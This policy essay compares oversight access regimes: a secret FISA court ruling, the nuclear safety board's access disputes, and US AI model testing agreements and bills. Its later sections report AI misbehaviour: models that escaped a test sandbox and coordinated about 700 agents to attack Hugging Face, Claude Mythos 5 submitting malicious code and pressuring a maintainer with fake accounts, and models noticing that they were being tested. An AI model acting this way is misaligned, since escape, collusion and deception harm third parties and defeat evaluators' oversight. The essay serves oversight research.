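In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The dates are strong evidence that it broke the law. The motive is less certain, since it had released an opinion against the FBI only a year earlier. However, that opinion concerned a single application, while the 2026 ruling could affect a vote on the whole programme.

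### What a deadline without a penalty achieves

The duty to publish has had some effect even here. Without it, outsiders would have had no date from which to measure any delay. Cotton supported renewing the programme, but he and Warner could still cite the law to ask for the ruling's release. Earlier requests had a weaker legal basis. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the American Civil Liberties Union asked the court in October 2016 to unseal its important rulings from 2001 to 2015. The surveillance courts eventually decided that they had no jurisdiction over the request, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

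However, the officials who must publish the document have not done so, because they also run or supervise the surveillance it criticises. The statute sets no penalty for delay. EPIC's suit may help, but the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material, and judges usually give weight to the government's view of what is secret. Even a successful suit could end after Congress has voted.

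Congress could let the court publish its own opinion on the 180th day, except for passages that the Director had specifically asked it to withhold. The judges would rule on those requests. Officials could still protect a sensitive technique, but they would have to ask the court to withhold it, and they could no longer keep an opinion secret by delaying. The judges might misjudge the danger of releasing a technical detail, so the government would need a way to appeal quickly before release.

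A harsher rule would end the surveillance authority if the opinion did not appear on time. Officials would then have a strong reason to meet the deadline, but the country could lose useful intelligence if they missed it, and a court or Congress might hesitate to enforce the rule. Bills that require public reports on AI tests raise the same question of who releases the report when the deadline passes.

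## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: engineers with a right to enter secret sites

The surveillance court's outside advisers see only what a judge gives them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) employs its own engineers, some of whom work full time at the plants that build and dismantle US nuclear weapons. The board checks how well the Department of Energy protects workers and the public at about 100 facilities on ten sites. No other federal agency does this independently of the department, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Under S. 2938, the department would also test AI models.

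Congress created the board in 1988. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government had shielded weapons production from outside scrutiny during the Cold War, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. The civilian reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl further eroded public trust. Legislators doubted that a department under pressure to produce weapons could also judge whether it was producing them safely.

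### What the board can demand

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the Secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Because the Secretary also grants the clearances, the department keeps some influence over who inspects it. Private contractors run many of the plants. They have to cooperate with the board only as far as their contracts require, and anything further needs their consent.

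Under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board*, the safety board can also issue subpoenas, and a court can punish anyone who defies one. The privacy board has to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The safety board can also station staff at any defense nuclear facility.

The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. In practice, the board leaves the design of warheads to others but reviews how workers assemble and disassemble them. The U.S. Code therefore entitles the board to any weapons information that the department holds and the board needs.

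The board cannot fine the department or its contractors, license a plant or shut one down. It does not write binding rules. It may not delay construction of a new plant through anything it does, or fails to do, when reviewing the design.

### What its engineers do

The board has about 110 staff, roughly 65 percent of them in technical posts. Resident inspectors work at five sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. They report on operations every week, and engineers report monthly on the other five sites. Congress funds the board, at $42 million in fiscal year 2026.

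GAO gives examples of problems that such a staff can find. The designers of a plutonium plant at Savannah River assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a written explanation. At Los Alamos, the contractor's safety document for moving radioactive material around the site did not analyse some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. An overseer that depended on briefings might have missed both problems.

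The board has not always been effective, despite its independence from the department. In 2018 two outside assessments found that its members were bitterly divided and that the quarrel had damaged the staff's work and morale. The staff's score for engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024.

### Recommendations the Secretary must answer

The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft, allows 30 days for comments, and then publishes the final version. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly, and the board may grant up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and sends them to Congress. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the Secretary must produce a plan within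 90 days and normally complete it within another year. Classified details are left out of the published versions. If the danger is imminent or severe, the President decides whether to accept the recommendation.

Recommendation 2020-1 shows how little this procedure can achieve even when the department agrees to act. In 2020 the board found that the department's safety rules were too weak to ensure consistent protection at its nuclear facilities. The department adopted a plan to fix them. The plan's most important item was a new nuclear safety order, which experts from industry, the department and the board helped to draft.

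The order and a revised standard for approving safety documents were due on December 27, 2024. A standard for classifying facilities by hazard was due on June 8, 2025. On May 8, 2025, the department told the board that changes within the department prevented it from estimating when it would finish any of the three. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that all three were still overdue. By July, the department had met none of its outstanding commitments under the plan.

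The department could rewrite rules quickly when it wanted to. On August 13, 2026, it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. The department called this a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. A letter of November 20 on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate, and said the changes ended standardized reporting of accidents and injuries.

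After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of Savannah River's tritium facilities, the board used a separate power to require yearly reports on improvements there. But the report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

### Order 140.1 and the 2019 amendment

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let the department, rather than the board, decide what access was appropriate and restricted the board's access to documents from the department's internal deliberations. Chris Roscetti, the board's technical director, warned that the order could cut the number of facilities open to the board by about 70 percent, according to Defense Daily. It could also put the department's standard safety analyses off limits. These describe the hazards of building, operating and cleaning up a plant, so the board's engineers would have had little to check without them.

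The board objected publicly at a hearing on August 28, 2018, and then in letters describing how the order harmed its work (Energy Communities Alliance, 2018). Congressional appropriators told the department to seek the views of the board and the public. In May 2019 the House Appropriations Committee asked for a GAO study, according to Exchange Monitor's *House Panel Seeks to Gauge Impact of DOE Order on Worker Safety* (2019).

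Congress amended the board's statute that December, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, changing "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". It added that access does not depend on a facility's hazard category, apparently in response to the feared loss of 70 percent of the facilities. It limited the Secretary to the two grounds for refusal described above, and required both the board and the Secretary to report denials to Congress twice a year. It also forbade the board to disclose protected material, including "deliberative process information", which implies that the board may see such material.

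The department replaced the order in June 2020. In October, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the original order had been inconsistent even with the old statute. The department had restricted the board's right of access even though that right had been fairly clear all along. The inspectors general believed their own right had been clear too. According to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020), the revised order did not end concerns about access, and the auditors called for a written agreement between the two agencies.

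The board and the Department of Energy signed an agreement in February 2022, and access recovered. The board reported no denials in the first half of that year, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). DNFSB (2025) again reported none for the first half of 2025. The board had needed almost four years, an act of Congress and the negotiated agreement to regain the access it had before May 2018.

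### Access withdrawn again

The recovery did not last. In 2025 the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments. The laboratory belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme. The NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from rules on fire suppression and workers' safety, although their own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The leaders conditionally approved it while the board was still waiting for access. The board could keep watching the project, but it could no longer advise before the decision.

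In early 2026 the NNSA stopped sending the board several regular reports, cut off its access to databases at the Nevada site and excluded its staff from safety meetings. In a memorandum of March 10, the department then told field offices not to share draft standards or deliberative information. Officials who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers.

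The memorandum, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest to the Secretary on April 29, gives the department's reasons. It describes the board as an advisory body whose authority covers only standards now in force, at facilities that are both nuclear and for defence. It adds that the President and the Secretary need to protect their own deliberations. The argument about facilities has some merit, because the Nevada site includes buildings outside the board's remit and the statute ties access to the board's responsibilities. The ban on drafts is much harder to defend after the 2019 amendment. The memorandum also cites the legal limit on the board's functions concerning nuclear weapons but omits the next sentence of the law, which guarantees access to information.

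One blocked review covered the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous. The board's staff had asked for 33 documents. The NNSA held two rounds of discussions with them, then paused its cooperation on March 11 while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. In July the board told Congress that it had been unable to carry out the review.

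That report, DNFSB (2026), called the restrictions the most significant in the board's history and listed eight explicit denials, along with many requests that the department had left unanswered. The 2019 amendment requires reports on requests that the Secretary denies, but not on those left unanswered. In January the board had therefore told Congress that the Secretary had formally denied nothing, although the dispute over the underground laboratory was already months old. By July it was calling the long silences "constructive denials". The Secretary had not answered the April letter either. A better access clause would treat a request as denied if it is not answered by a deadline.

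In its letters of January and April, the board does not mention using its subpoena power. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

In the summer of 2026 the board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports, the monthly site reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department to review them for sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The law requires the board to publish its recommendations but lets it choose whether to issue other unclassified reports. The board could therefore stop publishing the inspectors' reports without breaking that rule, even though the public had come to rely on them.

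### One member left

The President appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. Three members make a quorum. The board last had five members in 2017. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025 when the chair's term ended. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left when his term expired on October 18, 2025. That left only Patricia Lee, a radiation safety specialist with more than 30 years' experience, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*.

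The law that restored the board's access contributed to this. Congress had also wanted a group of quarrelling members to leave, so it barred members from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum. By October 2025 the board had no quorum, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to leave. Finding replacements is slow. The two members then serving told GAO that their own nominations and confirmations had each taken more than a year. President Trump had announced no nominees by the summer of 2026, and in November the Arms Control Association was still criticising the White House for not nominating enough members.

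Since January 2026, when it had gone a year without a quorum, the board has been unable to hold hearings or issue formal recommendations. Its staff can still inspect plants and write to the department, but the Secretary does not have to reply to their advice. According to Exchange Monitor, Summers had prepared for this by delegating some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the department.

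In 2025 department officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it. By April 2026, according to the board, some officials were citing its lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer its requests. The statute does not make the department's duty to cooperate depend on a quorum. The White House requested $45 million for the board for fiscal year 2027, more than Congress had given it the year before, so money was not the problem.

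### Differences from AI testing

Congress can order the Secretary of Energy to cooperate because the plants belong to the government. An AI developer owns its models, so a testing law would have to impose the duty to cooperate directly on the company. The clause on nuclear contractors would be a poor template, because a developer with no government contract could withhold its consent. However, a court could enforce an order against a company without intervening in a dispute within the executive branch.

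Nuclear plants also stay in one place, so an inspector can spend years at Pantex learning which procedures workers tend to skip. An AI developer, however, can copy a model to another data centre overnight and replace it within months. A resident inspector at an AI company would therefore need continuing access to the computers that train and run its models, as well as a desk in its offices.

The board's engineers know how plutonium behaves in a fire and what amounts and arrangements of it can start a chain reaction. They can compare a plant's design with written standards and explain any shortfall to a legislator. AI testers have fewer settled standards, and specialists may disagree about whether a worrying test result predicts harm outside the laboratory, so a developer could dispute a finding more easily than the department can dispute that a building lacks a sprinkler.

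Under S. 2938, the department would demand access instead of resisting it. Its treatment of the board is therefore weak evidence of how it would deal with AI developers, but better evidence of how it might treat anyone Congress appointed to check its testing.

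## AI model testing by agreement, without a statute

The nuclear safety board has a legal right to enter weapons plants, although the Department of Energy has lately resisted it. US government testers have no comparable right to examine AI models. No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before releasing it, so officials have to ask for access. Developers have mostly agreed, on terms that are only partly public.

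### CAISI's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the Commerce Department. In August 2024 CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover the other frontier developers.

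On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST did not name the tested models or give any results in its announcement.

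CAISI's testers work for the government, and the developers do not choose or pay them, so in those respects they count as independent technical staff. But the Commerce Department has also designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. CAISI must therefore keep up good relations with the companies, which gives it some reason to avoid disputes with them, especially when no law obliges them to send it another model.

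### Executive Order 14409

The White House took a larger role on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An earlier draft, published by Politico in May, gave the government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order.

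*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) of a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

The order also called for a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

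The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could offer three days without departing from it. It does not specify whether safeguards must be off during a test. It requires no public summary, and it promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. One clause rules out reading this part of the order as a mandatory licensing or approval system.

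The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, major developers might also decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

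The NSA has the technical staff for this task, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that tests a company's models while hoping to use them may be reluctant to offend the company. It may also prefer not to disclose new weaknesses it finds in other people's software.

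### A framework only the companies have read

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of August 1. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was complete, but would not describe its contents. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it "to everyone".

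Goryachev (2026) reported in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House went through its AI framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, says that neither Congress nor the public has read the framework. It applies only to certain models whose developers keep their code private, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

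On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis, and the names of the companies taking part. It sued on September 1. About a week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House to urge publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). By mid-September, the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the disclosure "very partly" revealing.

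Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 the government withheld in full all 30 records it had found in those categories, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of them is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of advice to the President.

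The first ground is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act protects only properly classified material. Either someone classified the framework after August 3, or the official's description was wrong, or the government is applying the exemption too broadly. A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private, but no court appears to have ruled on the withholding by early December.

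The government had to list what it was withholding, and the list shows that the system is in use. It includes 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House cyber office. It pointed to a seven-page draft of an executive order from May for the legal basis of the framework, and it is withholding that draft too.

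Outsiders therefore know that officials help decide who may use some models first, but not how long the government's tests last in practice, what the testers may examine, or what happens when a test goes badly. Some secrecy about the benchmarks makes sense, because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to answer them, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA worries about most. Those reasons do not obviously justify keeping secret a procedure the White House has already shown to several companies.

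### Whether a developer can refuse

Formally, a developer can decline to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how extensive a system it creates for reviewing models. Events soon after the signing suggested that refusing might have negative consequences.

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of access to both. The bureau relied on an export power that it had never before used to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 before the bureau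 lifted all the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this without issuing a public order.

The new review framework did not exist yet, so the bureau was not punishing Anthropic for refusing it. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model now knows that CAISI's parent department can take a product off the market in an afternoon. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the order.

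In a separate dispute, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called that designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The dispute concerned a contract, not model testing, but it shows that an agency was willing to punish a developer unlawfully and that a court was willing to stop it.

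Approval before release is therefore voluntary in law but less clearly so in practice. Government pressure of this sort is a poor substitute for a statutory access right. A threat to block exports can get a model withdrawn, but it does not entitle testers to log files or internal test results. Officials can also make such threats for reasons that have little to do with safety. A statute would specify what the developer must provide and by when, and a court could decide whether a demand went too far.

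### What different levels of access reveal

Two testers with "access" to a model may be able to learn very different things. Suppose each wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers.

A tester with query access can only type requests and read the answers, as a customer does. If the model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it has the skill to fulfill it. Rewording the request a few hundred times may get an answer, but if it does not, some untried wording might still work.

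If the developer removes the safeguards, the tester can measure a model's dangerous skills directly. The developer supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse and turns off the filters that block dangerous answers. The tester can then give the model a mock hospital network to attack and see how far it gets. This test shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, but it reveals little about how easily they would fail, so a thorough tester also needs the ordinary version.

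Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the full text from customers. A tester who can read it has some chance of telling whether a model that failed the hospital test was trying. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, and it found passages in which the model recognised that METR was testing it. METR would probably have missed this if it had seen only the answers. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer.

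The deepest access is to the model's weights. A tester who has them, or can run code that uses them on the developer's computers, can train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The tester can also examine activity inside the model as it runs, and can calculate how each small change to a request would alter the response. Using those calculations to search for wordings that defeat the safeguards is much more efficient than guessing. But anyone who steals the weights can run the model without restriction, so developers guard them closely.

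In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that query access, which most audits of leading models then relied on, could not support a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have access to the weights and to other information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. To limit the risk of theft, they proposed technical, physical and legal protections. They also thought auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers cannot interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing how thoroughly the auditor could examine the model.

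Some testers have since gained more access. CAISI "frequently", but not necessarily always, receives models without safeguards, and METR has seen model reasoning that customers cannot see. But NIST did not mention access to weights or reasoning when it announced the May agreements.

### What evaluators report about their terms

Outside evaluators have been fairly open about their limits. METR's reports on GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 both required OpenAI's approval, and METR disclosed this each time. Readers can therefore discount its conclusions, but they cannot know what the reports would have contained without that condition.

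Even government testers have run short of time. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The 30 days in the US order would help only if developers gave testers most of that time and sent the version they intended to release. A tester who spends three weeks on an early version may have to guess whether the results apply to the released one.

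Some evidence also favours agreements. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Protect Democracy, the two groups reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The groups published their analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

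The public report came about six weeks after the incident, which is fast for confidential oversight. The surveillance court's ruling of March 2026 was still secret in December. But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what to show them, and an attack on another company would have been hard to hide. A developer has less reason to invite outsiders in when a worrying result appears only on its own computers.

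In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report that was awkward for both the institute and Anthropic. It describes a July test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

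The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

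The case shows that a tester without a statutory access right can publish bad news, including about its own mistake. It probably helps that the British government, not the developer, pays the institute's staff. But the institute still needs developers to agree to each test. In September, between the test and the published account, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, and the institute had no legal power to insist. No public evidence connects that decision with the July incident.

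### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems without permission. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company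 fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies did not set dates until December. Trump had announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office is also responsible for releasing the overdue surveillance ruling. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance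 by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The December deadline is for hiring the auditor. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no date for finishing an audit. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

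Under this arrangement each company hires its auditor and presumably pays the fee. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the published commitments specifies whether the auditor may run a model without safeguards, read its reasoning or examine its weights. They neither require the auditor to publish anything nor forbid the company to edit or suppress a report. The contracts, which the companies' lawyers will help write, will have to settle these questions. So far the auditors are in much the same position as the hypothetical testing firm that spent ten days on a model and hoped to be hired again.

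Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but with safeguards that the accord does not yet have. The law requires the audit and makes the company publish the auditor's opinion. A regulator inspects the auditors, who have detailed accounting standards to apply. So far, the AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The board committee may still do some good, since a director who has received a damning written report will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

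### The case for agreements

The best argument for testing by agreement is that it already happens. CAISI completed its first 40 evaluations although Congress had passed no law requiring them, and several bills that would require such testing were still pending in early December 2026. Models can change substantially while a committee holds hearings. The nuclear safety board took almost four years to recover access it had lost, even though it had a statute.

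Agreements also encourage companies to help. A developer's engineers can prepare a version without safeguards and explain its quirks, while a developer compelled by law might send its lawyers and comply as narrowly as possible. This advantage lasts only while cooperation suits the company. The FBI cooperated with the Justice Department's inspector general for years before its lawyers objected. A legal right need not end informal cooperation, because both sides can still negotiate the details and use the law only when talks fail.

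Security is a more serious concern. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Under an agreement, a developer can refuse to let its weights leave its premises. A law could allow this too by letting government testers work on the developer's computers, much as the nuclear safety board's inspectors work inside the plants. The European Union can already legally demand access to some models.

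Agreements are easier to revise than statutes. NIST says it drafted the May agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, and a law that listed particular tests would soon be out of date. But flexibility can weaken a test. CAISI's agreements changed when the administration's priorities did, and the 90-day review became a 30-day one before anyone had tried it. Congress could avoid much of this by setting in law the right of access, a minimum testing period and the duty to publish, and leaving the choice of tests to the testers.

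## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, would instead place developers under a legal duty to the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy a broad legal right of access, including to a model's weights. The bill does much less to settle who would carry out the tests and what the public would learn from them.

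### What developers would have to do

The duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy whatever is needed for the programme. This may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and detailed information about its design and training.

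With the weights and code, government testers could examine a model far more deeply than CAISI's agreements are known to allow. But the list leaves out the developer's own test results, records of user conversations and interviews with staff. A developer could argue that these are not "necessary to carry out the program", and the bill names no one to decide what is necessary. The bill gives the Secretary no subpoena power and no right to enter a developer's premises, although the nuclear safety board has both powers at the department's own sites. It also lacks the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which Congress needed to end the inspectors general's dispute.

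Nobody may deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with these duties. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum fine probably would not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the sum high enough to do so. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it less than 2 percent of its revenue. A start-up that had substantially modified someone else's open model would face the same minimum, and might not have the training data the Secretary wanted. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could appeal.

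S. 2938 bars deployment only by developers who fail to cooperate. It contains no safety criteria and no approval step. A developer that had handed over everything could release a model even if the model had just broken into the testers' mock power grid. The Secretary could warn Congress, but could not use the bill to stop the release. Some early accounts described the bill as stricter than this. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that no model could reach customers until it met required safety criteria, and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval".

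The bill does not define "participate", so it is unclear whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. A company might enrol one day and release its model the next. An unfriendly official might treat a company's refusal to adopt a recommended safety measure as a failure to participate. The duty would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, so developers could be required to join a programme that did not yet exist.

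### The testing programme

The programme must "offer standardized and classified testing" to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which the system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

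The testers must try to defeat a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. Their red teams, which play the part of attackers, need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Each developer receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified. The department must also recommend ways to contain a dangerous system.

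Some of these dangers are much easier to test for than others. A red team can see whether a model breaks into a mock power station, but damage to the labour market depends on decisions by thousands of employers. The definition of loss of control is so broad that it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200 would count. Testers would have to decide which failures were serious for their results to be useful.

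Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the results so far. If the department takes its full 90 days to start the programme, it will have about nine months to collect those results. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. The Secretary must update the plan every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

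If artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, the department must also develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and alter itself in ways that escape human control.

S. 2938 is mainly a way for Congress to gather evidence before writing a permanent law. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, called testing before deployment important but "not enough" and wanted developers to also report harmful events after release. The bill defines "adverse incident" at length but does not require developers to report such incidents.

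### Who would test, and who would see the results

The Department of Energy would set the testing terms, which is better than leaving them to a contract written by the developer's lawyers. But the bill itself fixes none of those terms, such as a minimum test length or a requirement that developers supply a version of the model without safeguards. Developers would hand over materials only when the Secretary of Energy asks, and the Secretary serves at the President's pleasure, so an administration friendly to the industry could ask for very little without changing the law.

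The bill also has no rules on the testers' qualifications, pay, clearances or ties to the industry. It would not prevent an engineer from testing a former employer's model, or from joining that company the following month. Coyle (2025) points out in *Review*, a commentary on a chemical security blog, that the bill provides no new money either. The department could probably assemble a capable team, since it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research, but the bill would not guarantee that team's independence.

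The department must arrange independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible". These too would be classified, so the outsiders would need government clearances. In a busy year, the department could decide that no outside assessment was feasible. Only Congress would have the job of checking the department's work. This gap is serious because the department has recently withheld documents from the board that oversees its nuclear sites.

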